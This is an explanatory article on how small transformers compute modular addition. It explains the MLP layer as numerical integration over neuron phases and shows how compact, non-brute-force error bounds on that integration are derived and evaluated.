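# Modular addition without black boxes: a neural network layer explained as numerical integration

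## The task, the network and the idea of a compact proof

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Small neural networks that perform this task have become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it runs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, examines the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the one part of these networks that earlier studies had described only by its inputs and outputs. This layer multiplies its input by a matrix, replaces every negative number in the result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The paper shows that the layer approximates an integral and uses this to calculate an upper limit on its error without running the network on every input. Yip, Agrawal and Gross presented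 an earlier version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The full preprint followed in December 2024, with Lawrence Chan as a fourth author.

### Numbers as angles

Reading a clock is modular addition with p = 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock, the hour hand points to 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The networks in the paper use p = 59, so the answer for 40 + 30 is 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59.

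The network's weights place each number at an angle on a circle, and angles wrap around. A turn of 370 degrees ends where a turn of 10 degrees does, so no part of the network has to subtract 59. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line.

The numbers can be arranged around the circle in a different order from usual. At frequency 12, for example, the number a is 12a/59 of a full turn from the starting point. Dropping whole turns, 40 is at 8/59 of a turn and 30 is at 6/59. Their angles add up to 14/59 of a turn, which is the position of 11. In the formulas below, k is the frequency times 2π/59, so ka is the angle of a in radians. The network that Yip and colleagues examine most closely has four of these key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22.

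The network needs several circles because one circle separates the answers poorly. Suppose the score of each candidate answer c is the cosine of the angle between c and a + b. The right answer scores 1, but on the frequency-12 circle an answer that is five too high is only 1/59 of a turn away and scores 0.994. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.987. Adding all four cosines with equal weight gives the right answer 4 and this wrong one about 0.85.

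### The network

The network is a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the architecture behind language models. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Attention, which moves information between positions, normally computes each position's weight from the input. Here the researchers fixed the weights for a and b at 1/2, so attention only averages what comes from them. The result goes into the MLP, which has 512 neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two further matrices turn the 512 neuron values into 59 scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

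A side path also carries the embeddings around the MLP, but it contributes little to the scores. Without it, the whole network fits on one line:

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ outᵢ(c) · ReLU( ½ inᵢ(a) + ½ inᵢ(b) )

The sum runs over the 512 neurons. Here inᵢ(a) is what the number a contributes to the input of neuron i, and outᵢ(c) is the weight from neuron i to answer c. Both come straight from the trained matrices.

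ReLU is the network's only nonlinear step. Without it, each logit would be the sum of one term that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c. Over all pairs (a, b), the logits of the correct answers would then have the same total as the logits of the answers one too high, so the correct answer could not have the highest logit for every pair.

Yip and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. After 10,000 passes through the data, it answered all 3,481 correctly. They repeated the training from 150 other random starting points. Networks of this kind often show grokking: they fit their training examples early and start to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. The paper studies the finished network rather than this process.

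### The clock and the pizza

The first detailed account of such a network came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their transformer had ordinary attention and added modulo 113. They concluded that it multiplies the cosines and sines of the two input angles and combines the products by the school identities

cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

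sin(k(a+b)) = sin(ka) cos(kb) + cos(ka) sin(kb)

The last matrices then compare the result with each candidate c. For each key frequency this gives the clock logit:

clock: cos(k(a+b−c))

The recipe depends on multiplying something computed from a by something computed from b. Ordinary attention can supply such products. Fixed attention cannot, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with fixed attention settle on a different method. They start from the average of the two points on the circle. With m for the mean of the two angles, k(a+b)/2, and d for half their difference, k(a−b)/2, the coordinates of that average are

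½ (cos ka + cos kb) = cos d · cos m

½ (sin ka + sin kb) = cos d · sin m

This midpoint lies at the angle m, half of what the network needs, or directly opposite if the factor cos d is negative. Doubling the angle cures both problems at once, since half of k(a+b) becomes k(a+b) and an error of half a turn becomes a full turn, which is no error. The job of the MLP is therefore to double an angle. The factor cos d survives as an absolute value:

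pizza: |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

All midpoints that belong to the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The method gets its name from the regions closest to each line, which look like pizza slices. It is weak where a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint then falls close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

The extra factor makes the two descriptions easy to tell apart in the data. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings of a fixed-attention network down to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula for about 75%. They also trained transformers at many settings between fixed and ordinary attention. More attention favoured the clock, less favoured the pizza, and wider networks needed more attention before the clock took over. (Anyone who reads the two papers side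 by side should know that fixed attention is "attention rate" 0 in Zhong's paper and 1 in Yip's.)

### What remained a black box

Neither account explains how a sum of 512 clipped values produces a cosine of the right angle. Nanda and colleagues computed the neurons' values for the possible inputs, combined them with the output weights and found that cos(k(a+b)) and sin(k(a+b)) explained more than 90% of the variance in the result. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted polynomials in the sines and cosines, and the network's loss, its measure of error, rose by only 3%. These results are good evidence about what the layer outputs. But Nanda and colleagues fitted the polynomials to recorded behaviour and did not show why these particular weights should produce them.

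Zhong and colleagues got closer to a mechanism. They noted that |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t, so absolute values can roughly double an angle. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the trained networks use a more complicated combination than this two-term formula. For one related network, they printed the weights of the 44 neurons used for a single circle, evaluated the neurons' combined output numerically, and showed that it closely follows a cosine of the doubled angle.

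The workshop poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, also titled *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, reproduces that block of decimals as its example of a brute-force treatment. The complaint seems to me only partly fair. The two-term formula is a real clue to the mechanism, but the list of decimals is as long as the trained layer it describes. Yip and colleagues also mention a formula that Andrey Gromov proposed in 2023 for networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. They think Gromov did not give enough evidence that trained networks follow it.

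### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The paper claims to explain a neural network layer, which requires a standard for what counts as an explanation. It takes that standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), with which it shares several authors.

A proof in this sense consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program once on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the number of operations in the run serves as the length of the proof. This length does not include the work of finding the proof. Jason Gross said in episode 40 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that compact proofs are quick to check and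 may be very hard to find.

Two programs can guarantee a minimum accuracy without any insight into the network. One runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. The other returns zero and computes nothing. A program between these extremes can run the network on some of the inputs and count the rest as failures, but its guarantee then grows at most in proportion to the computation. Running half of the inputs, for example, guarantees at most 50%. Doing better requires handling many inputs in one step, which requires knowing what they have in common. The program must use the worst possible value for anything about the network that it does not compute, or the guarantee would not hold. A poor explanation leaves many of these worst-case values in place and gives a loose bound, so a proof that is both short and tight needs a good explanation.

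Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do it by paying about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copying whatever they attend to. The authors turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths, with these averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | What the program goes through | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
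| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | every sequence of four numbers | about 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other) | about 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | combinations of two numbers | about 2^21 | 0.70 |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, yet the cubic proof's accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by a further factor of sixteen lowers the bound by another 25 points. This is partly because of noise, small leftovers in the weights with no visible pattern. They do little harm in practice, but the bound must hold even if they combine in the worst way.

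One step in the best sub-cubic proof relies on some parts of the network barely changing with one of the numbers. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 0.70 to 0.35 for about the same amount of computation. This comparison bears directly on whether understanding the network helps to prove more about it. The general link between understanding and proof length is more tentative, since it rests on 102 strategies that one team devised for one toy task.

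Brute force was still possible for four numbers and took about a minute. Gross told Filan that for twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

### A bound in linear time

The maximum-finding networks had attention but no MLP, and Gross and colleagues left MLPs to future work. This omission matters because the nonlinearity in an MLP prevents an easy kind of compression. Consecutive linear layers can be multiplied into a single matrix, but if there is a ReLU between them, each matrix has to be described separately. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts seem to be the hardest to compress.

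The modular addition network is a natural next case because, with attention fixed, its MLP is the only nonlinear part. Checking that layer by brute force means running all 3,481 pairs through it, which takes time proportional to 3,481 × 512 × 128, or about 228 million. Yip and colleagues set a target proportional to 512 × 128 + 3,481, or about 69,000. This is linear in the number of the layer's parameters, and it is as low as one can reasonably aim, since a faster program would not have time to read every weight.

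For a network this small, the saving has no practical value, because brute force is fast and the network was already known to get every sum right. The target is useful as a test of the explanation. A linear-time program cannot check the layer's output for every pair, so it has to rely on a general account of how the neurons work together. If that account is wrong or too rough, the resulting bound will be vacuous, permitting an error as large as the quantity the layer is supposed to compute.

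## How the neurons add up to an integral

Each neuron in the network has 59 input weights, one for each number, and 59 output weights, one for each possible answer. One frequency, two amplitudes and one angle describe these 118 weights almost completely. When the weights are written this way, the sum over neurons becomes a standard approximation of an integral.

### Each neuron as a pair of waves

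Any list of 59 numbers is the sum of a constant and 29 cosine waves, each with its own frequency, amplitude and phase (the angle by which the wave is shifted). Yip and colleagues split every neuron's weights into such waves and found that one wave dominates. For most of the 512 neurons, the largest wave accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. The two waves almost always have the same frequency, which is one of the network's four key frequencies. The neurons therefore fall into four groups, and a neuron i in the group with frequency k has approximately the weights

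inᵢ(a) ≈ rᵢ cos(ka + φᵢ)

outᵢ(c) ≈ qᵢ cos(kc + ψᵢ)

Here rᵢ and qᵢ are the amplitudes, φᵢ is the input phase and ψᵢ is the output phase. (The paper places φ slightly differently from one equation to the next. The formulas below follow the version in its integral.)

The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, up to whole turns. At frequency 12, a straight line fitted to the phases has an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The input phases are also spread around the whole circle. At frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, or about three degrees, which implies a group of about 116 neurons.

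To see why the doubling is useful, consider what a neuron receives. Attention averages the contributions of a and b, and the average of two cosines is a product:

½ inᵢ(a) + ½ inᵢ(b) ≈ rᵢ cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)

When the first cosine is positive, the neuron is most active when k(a+b)/2 = −φᵢ, that is, when k(a+b) = −2φᵢ. Its output weight is largest for the answer c whose angle kc equals −ψᵢ. If ψᵢ = 2φᵢ, these two angles are the same, so each neuron is most active for the sums whose answers have its largest output weights.

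### From the sum to the integral

With these waves in place of the weights, the contribution of one group of neurons to the logit of answer c is

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[σ cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ = rᵢqᵢ, and σ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of cos(k(a−b)/2). The size of that cosine can move outside the sum for two reasons. It is the same for every neuron in the group, and ReLU(xy) = x·ReLU(y) whenever x is positive. This is where the extra factor in the pizza logits comes from. For p = 59 it can be as small as 0.027, but it is never zero, because 59 is odd.

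The remaining sum has the form of a quadrature, an approximation of an integral by a weighted sum. Sort the neurons by phase and draw a rectangle for each, with width wᵢ and a height given by the rest of the term. If the rectangles cover the circle evenly, their total area is close to the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues found an exact formula for that area:

∫ ReLU[σ cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

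The proof takes a few lines. Let σ = 1 and measure each phase from the point where the neurons are most active, so that θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. The limits of integration can stay the same, because everything repeats after a full turn. With x for k(a+b−c), the second cosine becomes

cos(2θ − x) = cos 2θ · cos x + sin 2θ · sin x

The sine term contributes nothing. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, whereas sin 2θ changes sign, so the two halves of the circle cancel. In the other term, cos x does not depend on θ and comes out of the integral. ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves

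cos x · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2

Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), this integral is ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔.

If σ = −1, replacing φ with φ + π reverses the sign inside ReLU and moves 2φ by a full turn, so the integral has the same value as before. A different half of the neurons is active, but it favours the same answers.

The result is largest when c is the remainder of a + b. Multiplying it by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| and adding up the four groups gives the pizza logits. The step from φ to 2φ produces the angle doubling that Zhong and colleagues observed in the layer's output.

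### A small example

Take a + b = 0 and c = 0, with σ = 1. The height of each rectangle is then ReLU(cos φ) · cos 2φ, and the exact integral is 0.667. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons of equal weight have these heights:

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| ±45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| ±67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 |
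| ±90° and beyond | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765. Each rectangle is π/8 wide, so the total area is 0.693, about 4% too high. With eight neurons, only the one at 0° contributes, and the area is π/4, or 0.785. With 32 neurons, the area is 0.673. Doubling the number of neurons cuts the error to about a quarter.

At that rate, 116 evenly spaced neurons would come within a tenth of a percent of the integral. The trained network's phases are far less regular. At frequency 12, the gaps between them have a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as their mean of 0.054, roughly as would be expected if the phases were independent random angles. If the phases were random and the weights equal, 116 neurons would typically miss the integral in this example by about 30%. The error Yip and colleagues measured by brute force is several times smaller, so the phases and weights must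 balance each other better than they would by chance.

### The infinite-width method

Yip and colleagues present the step from sum to integral as a general method, the "infinite-width lens". Suppose that an output of some layer is a sum of terms wᵢ f(x; ξᵢ), where x is the layer's input and ξᵢ is a number that identifies neuron i. As the layer gets wider, the sum approaches a constant times the integral of f(x; ξ) over ξ. If that integral has a known formula, the formula describes the output for every input at once. The method has three conditions:

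- A single continuous variable ξ must distinguish the neurons, at least locally.
- Each weight wᵢ must be roughly proportional to the distance between the neuron's two neighbours, so that the rectangles fill the range without large gaps or overlaps.
- The function f must change only slightly from one neuron to the next, whatever the input.

In the modular addition network, ξ is the input phase φ. The second condition holds only roughly, because some of the rectangles overlapped when Yip and colleagues centred each one on its own phase. The third holds because the neurons' phases are close together and f has no jumps. This condition makes it possible to bound each rectangle's error without knowing the input, which a linear-time bound requires.

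A layer might satisfy all three conditions and still give an integral with no known formula. The integral here can be solved because the input separates into a + b, which determines the answer, and a − b, which does not. Each neuron's input is the product of a factor that depends on a + b and one that depends on a − b, and changing a + b only shifts the phases at which neurons are active.

### How often the structure recurs

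These measurements come from one network, but Yip and colleagues repeated some of them on all 151 training runs, most of which produced three to five key frequencies. In 100 of the networks, each neuron's input and output have the same dominant frequency, excluding neurons whose largest component is a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons break this pattern.

They checked the phases only in the 100 networks with a perfect match. In 78 of these, the line relating output phase to input phase has an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. This confirms the doubling in about half of the 151 networks. The criterion is strict, since a network fails if even one frequency fits badly.

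Only 54 of the 100 networks pass the test for even spacing, which requires the average gap between phases to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. The test gives only weak evidence for or against even spacing, because the two quantities are nearly equal for independent random phases, so a network with such phases would pass or fail largely by chance.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, and again found one frequency per neuron and doubled phases. They measured the spread of the phases within a group by averaging the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. All the averages were close to zero.

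Their analysis of a simpler network, which squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, explains why these averages matter. In that network, a neuron's contribution to answer c is proportional to

cos²(k(a−b)/2) · [cos(k(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(kc + 2φ) + cos(k(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful one and is the same for every neuron in the group. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel across the group if the averages for 2φ and 4φ are zero. Both evenly spaced and irregular phases can achieve this. ReLU adds further terms of the same kind, which get smaller at higher multiples of φ.

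Phase doubling is a special case of a broader rule that each neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases for a and b. The two input phases are equal in the network that Yip and colleagues studied because both numbers pass through the same weights, but they can differ in a network with separate weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with separate weights on addition modulo 97. Across 15 runs, the correlation between the output phase and the sum of the input phases was 0.9986 among neurons with a clear dominant frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same rule for a generalized form of modular addition, with input phases spread uniformly across neurons.

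Swaroop found that the input weights in those networks were close to square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low value, rather than cosine waves. This does not seem to apply to the network that Yip and colleagues examined, because the main frequency of a perfect square wave accounts for only 81% of its variance, and they measured 96% for most neurons.

### Why training doubles the phases

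The output weights start at random, so something in training must align them with the input weights. He and colleagues derived how this happens in a simplified setting, with squared inputs, very small initial weights and training on all pairs at once. While the weights are small, the neurons do not affect one another, and neither do the different frequencies within a neuron. For each frequency there are then only three quantities to follow: the input amplitude r, the output amplitude q and the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. They change at the rates

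dr/dt ≈ 2p · r · q · cos D

dq/dt ≈ p · r² · cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p · (4q + r²/q) · sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.) The last equation moves D towards zero from either side, unless D is exactly half a turn. There D stays still until the slightest disturbance starts it moving. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons with random initial phases, the input phases stay uniformly spread while each output phase becomes twice its input phase. The spread around the circle therefore comes from the random starting weights.

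The first two equations show why one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. Both amplitudes grow fastest when D is near zero, and larger amplitudes speed up both growth and alignment, so a small initial advantage compounds. If all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

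These proofs assume that each neuron squares its input, and the proofs about alignment also assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency. He and colleagues proved a weaker result for ReLU. If a neuron already consists of two cosine waves with doubled phases, the next training step does not rotate them and adds only a little at other frequencies. A ReLU neuron therefore tends to keep this pattern once it has it, but the evidence that ReLU neurons reach the pattern from random weights is experimental.

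Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reached similar conclusions for smooth activation functions, starting from statistics of the training data. In their account, a frequency has to grow fast enough to overcome weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. They tested their simplified equations on a network with 50 neurons and p = 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those.

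Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a single ReLU neuron does not always settle on one frequency. The proof starts with a neuron that is active for only one pair of inputs and whose output weight for the correct answer is too low. Training reduces the neuron's activity to zero, after which the neuron receives no further updates. Its weights then contain every frequency equally, so for p = 59, each of the 29 frequencies would have about 3.4% of the total. An appendix, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, adds a neuron that stays active and memorises a single pair.

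Such starting points have a positive probability for every prime p ≥ 5, so it is impossible to prove that every ReLU neuron trained this way ends up with a single frequency. But for p = 59, the starting point in the main proof is extremely unlikely, because the neuron would have to be inactive for 3,480 of the 3,481 pairs. The result also assumes training without weight decay. A few neurons without a single frequency would probably do little harm in a full network. When Swaroop switched off all the neurons without a clear dominant frequency, accuracy changed by only 0.0004 on average.

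Wang and colleagues proved a result for a whole ReLU network with cosine weights, in which each neuron has two independent random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1. The proof averages over the phases and arrives at essentially the same integral, but without the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, because the two input phases vary independently. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, the two input phases are equal, and the factor remains.

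The theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes. For p = 59, its lower bound on the probability of a correct answer rises above zero only at nearly 600 million neurons. Far fewer are enough in practice: networks of this kind that Swaroop built for p = 97, with frequencies spread over the whole range, averaged 97.9% accuracy with 256 neurons and 99.99% with 512.

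## Bounding the error without running every input

The theorem by Wang and colleagues concerns networks with random phases, while Yip and colleagues bound the error of a single trained network using its actual phases and weights. For each key frequency, they calculate one upper bound on the difference between the sum over neurons and the integral, which holds for all a, b and c.

### The half of ReLU that carries the integral

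Their first step is to split the nonlinear function in two:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The halves x/2 and |x|/2 add up to x when x is positive and cancel when x is negative. In the integral, the x/2 half gives the product of a wave that completes one cycle per turn and a wave that completes two. This product integrates to zero over a full turn, so the integral's entire value comes from the |x|/2 half.

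Yip and colleagues judge a bound by comparing it with the size of the integral, which is impossible if the integral is zero. They therefore apply the bound only to the absolute value. The x/2 half is linear, so they can describe it exactly with a 59 × 59 table that has one column for each input number. (It still affects the logits, through the neurons' secondary frequencies.)

Without the factor ½, the curve to integrate is

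h(φ) = |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ)

Its integral over the full circle is 4/3 · cos(k(a+b−c)), twice the value for the whole ReLU. The sign σ disappears because |−x| = |x|.

### The calculation

For each group of neurons with the same main frequency, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by input phase φᵢ.
2. Scale their weights wᵢ so that they add up to 2π, and lay rectangles of these widths end to end around the circle in the same order.
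3. For each neuron, measure the distances d₁ and d₂ from its phase to the two edges of its rectangle. The largest possible error is d₁² + d₂² if the phase lies inside the rectangle, and the difference between the two squares if it lies outside.
4. Add up these errors.
5. Add wᵢ·|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| for every neuron, to allow for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

(The preprint prints the two cases in step 3 the wrong way round.)

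Step 3 relies on a limit to how steep the curve h can be. By the product rule, its slope is at most |sin u · cos v| + 2|cos u · sin v|, where u = k(a+b)/2 + φ and v = kc + 2φ. This is no more than 2(|sin u · cos v| + |cos u · sin v|), and the sum in parentheses never exceeds 1, so the slope is at most 2. The curve has a kink wherever cos u = 0, but it is no steeper there.

The rectangle for neuron i has height h(φᵢ). At a distance z from φᵢ, the curve differs from that height by at most 2z. Integrating 2z from the phase to an edge at distance d gives d², which is why the error bound contains squared distances.

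The widths of the rectangles depend on the weights but the phases do not, so a rectangle may lie some way from its own phase, which makes the bound much larger. A rectangle 0.05 wide and centred on its phase adds 0.00125 to the bound. If its nearer edge is 0.1 away from the phase, it adds 0.0125, ten times as much. The curve repeats after a full turn, so the rectangles can start anywhere on the circle, and Yip and colleagues use the starting point that gives the lowest total.

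Step 5 works because changing an angle by some amount, in radians, changes its cosine by no more than that amount. The error is at most 0.14 at frequency 12 and 0.06 or 0.07 at the other three. Dividing these bounds by 2π, the sum of the widths, gives average deviations from exact doubling of about 1.3 degrees at frequency 12 and slightly more than half a degree at the others.

None of the five steps uses a, b or c. These numbers shift the curve and change its shape, but its slope stays within the same limit. One total therefore covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer.

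Apart from the sorting, the calculation takes one pass over the neurons and another 59 steps to find the average size of the integral, which is far fewer steps than the layer has weights. But it requires first extracting the phases and amplitudes from the trained matrices, which include 30,208 input weights (59 for each of 512 neurons). Yip and colleagues do not give a description of the layer that can be checked in fewer than 30,208 steps. They leave this to future work, but expect it to be fairly straightforward.

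### Evenly spaced neurons

An ideal group shows how good this kind of bound can be. Suppose that it has n neurons of equal weight, evenly spaced, with exactly doubled output phases. Each rectangle is 2π/n wide with the phase in the middle, so both distances are π/n and the rectangle adds 2π²/n² to the bound. The total for n rectangles is

2π²/n ≈ 19.7/n

The average size of the integral over the possible sums is 4/3 · 2/π, or about 0.85. Always answering zero would therefore be wrong by about 0.85 on average, so an error bound is vacuous unless it is below that.

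| Evenly spaced neurons | Bound | Largest true error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.23 | 0.053 |
| 24 | 0.82 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.0008 |

With fewer than 24 neurons, the bound is vacuous even for this perfect arrangement. With 128 neurons, the average size of the four groups in the trained network, the bound is well below the signal but still nearly 200 times the largest true error.

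Choosing the phases differently would not improve the bound. In *Optimally Adaptive Integration of Univariate Lipschitz Functions*, Baran, Demaine and Katz show that for a function on an interval of length 1 with slopes up to 1, n evenly spaced samples guarantee an error in the integral of at most 1/(4n). If all the samples turn out to be equal, no other choice of n points guarantees a smaller error. For an interval of length 2π and slopes up to 2, the bound becomes exactly 2π²/n.

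Baran and colleagues get a tighter bound when neighbouring samples differ, because a curve that climbs steeply from one sample to the next can deviate less in between. But the samples here are the heights of the rectangles, which depend on a, b and c. Using them would require a separate calculation for each input, which the method is meant to avoid.

The large gap between the bound and the true error is typical of periodic functions. Weideman (2002), in *Numerical Integration of Periodic Functions*, discusses a textbook exercise in which students integrate e^(cos x) over a full turn with ten rectangles. The standard error estimate, which uses the largest second derivative, gives 0.28, but the true error is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate is so much larger because it doesn't account for cancellation: over a full period, overestimates in some places largely cancel underestimates in others.

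Kinks weaken the cancellation. For |sin(x/2)|, which has one kink per turn, Weideman shows that doubling the number of points divides the error by about four. The curve in the network has two kinks per turn. Its true error falls at the same rate, as the last two rows of the table show, whereas the slope bound only halves when the number of points doubles.

### The bound for the trained network

The real phases are irregular and the weights are unequal. Yip and colleagues calculated the same version of the bound for each of the network's four frequencies and got values between 0.44 and 0.59, roughly three to four times the ideal value for a group of 128.

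They then improved the bound with a symmetry. The curve h repeats after half a turn, because both |cos u| and cos(kc + 2φ) do. A neuron at phase φ is therefore equivalent to one at φ + π, so all the neurons can be moved to one half of the circle, where the rectangles are half as wide and more likely to be close to their phases. Doubling the error for the half circle gives a valid bound for the whole circle. For evenly spaced neurons, this at best halves the bound, which happens when the moved phases fall midway between the others.

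| | Freq. 12 | Freq. 18 | Freq. 21 | Freq. 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integration bound, full circle | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Integration bound, half circle doubled | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Error from inexact phase doubling | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sum of the previous two rows | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, relative to the average signal | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
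| True relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

(The small discrepancies are due to rounding.) All four relative bounds are below 1, so none is vacuous. This is the paper's main quantitative result. It shows, without running every input, that the integral describes the absolute-value half's behavior at the main frequencies to within about half to two thirds of the average signal.

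The true errors are 11 to 16 times smaller than the bounds, partly because errors cancel inside each rectangle. Where the curve is rising, it is below the rectangle's top on one side of the phase and above it on the other. The bound adds the absolute values of these two errors, but they cancel exactly if the rectangle is centred on the phase and the curve is straight there. The rest of the difference comes from errors that partly cancel between neighbouring neurons. If phases are crowded in one part of the circle and sparse in the next, the first part counts for too much and the second for too little.

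Yip and colleagues tried to account for the second effect by centring each rectangle on its own phase and measuring how much the rectangles overlap. They found no efficient way to calculate the cancellation, and the bounds they could prove this way were too crude. They attribute this to an incomplete understanding of the numerical integration, which seems right, since nobody has explained how the network's phases and weights come to balance each other so well.

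### Other training runs

Yip and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 100 networks with perfectly matching frequencies, which have 358 frequency groups in total. In 295 groups (82%), the true errors for both halves of ReLU are all below 0.1. The median integration bound for these groups is 0.40, or 47% of the average signal, and 99% of the bounds are below the signal.

The first network's result was therefore not luck. But the researchers picked the 295 groups by their true errors, which they found by brute force, and the median doesn't cover the other 63 groups or the 51 networks they had already set aside. The researchers conclude that the method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever a network integrates numerically, though "almost whenever" would fit the 99% better.

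### The whole ReLU

Testing only the absolute value makes the error bound smaller relative to the signal. Adding back the linear half of the ReLU halves the signal but leaves the error bound about as large. For the whole ReLU, the integral is 2/3 · cos(k(a+b−c)), with an average size of 0.42, while the steepest possible slope is still 2.

ReLU is zero on half of the circle, so apart from some boundary effects, only half of the rectangles can contribute errors for any given input. Since the bound must hold for every input, Yip and colleagues count the half with the largest errors. At frequency 12, this lowers the full-circle integration bound only from 0.59 to 0.55, probably because a minority of badly placed rectangles accounts for most of the bound.

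Their best totals for the whole ReLU are 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, in the same order of frequencies. The first is above 0.42, so it is vacuous. The other three are between 80% and 95% of the signal.

Even these three are doubtful, because the calculation again moves all the neurons to one half of the circle, and the curve for the whole ReLU does not repeat after half a turn. If a group's phases were evenly spread over only one half of the circle, the calculation would give a small bound. But for some inputs almost no neuron would be active, and the group would output nearly zero where the integral can be as large as 2/3. Without moving the neurons, the totals are 0.68, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42, and none is clearly below the signal.

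### Error and accuracy

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues guarantee a minimum accuracy, while the integration bound only limits how far a sum can be from an integral.

The integration bound might still imply good accuracy if the errors it allows were smaller than the margin between the logits of right and wrong answers. The average signal of 0.85 is not enough to check this, because it is an average over sums, not a margin. A rough check is possible under three favourable assumptions: the four groups have equal weights, only the absolute-value half at the main frequencies contributes to the logits, and a = b, which makes the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| equal to 1.

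The right answer then gets 4/3 from each frequency, or 5.33 in total. The next-highest logit belongs to an answer that is off by 19. Its cosines at frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 are 0.66, 0.29, 0.08 and 0.86, which give it a logit of 2.52, so the margin is about 2.8. The half-circle bounds for the four frequencies add up to 1.86. If the right logit is too low by that much and the wrong one too high by the same amount, the margin shrinks by about 3.7, so the bounds do not rule out a wrong prediction.

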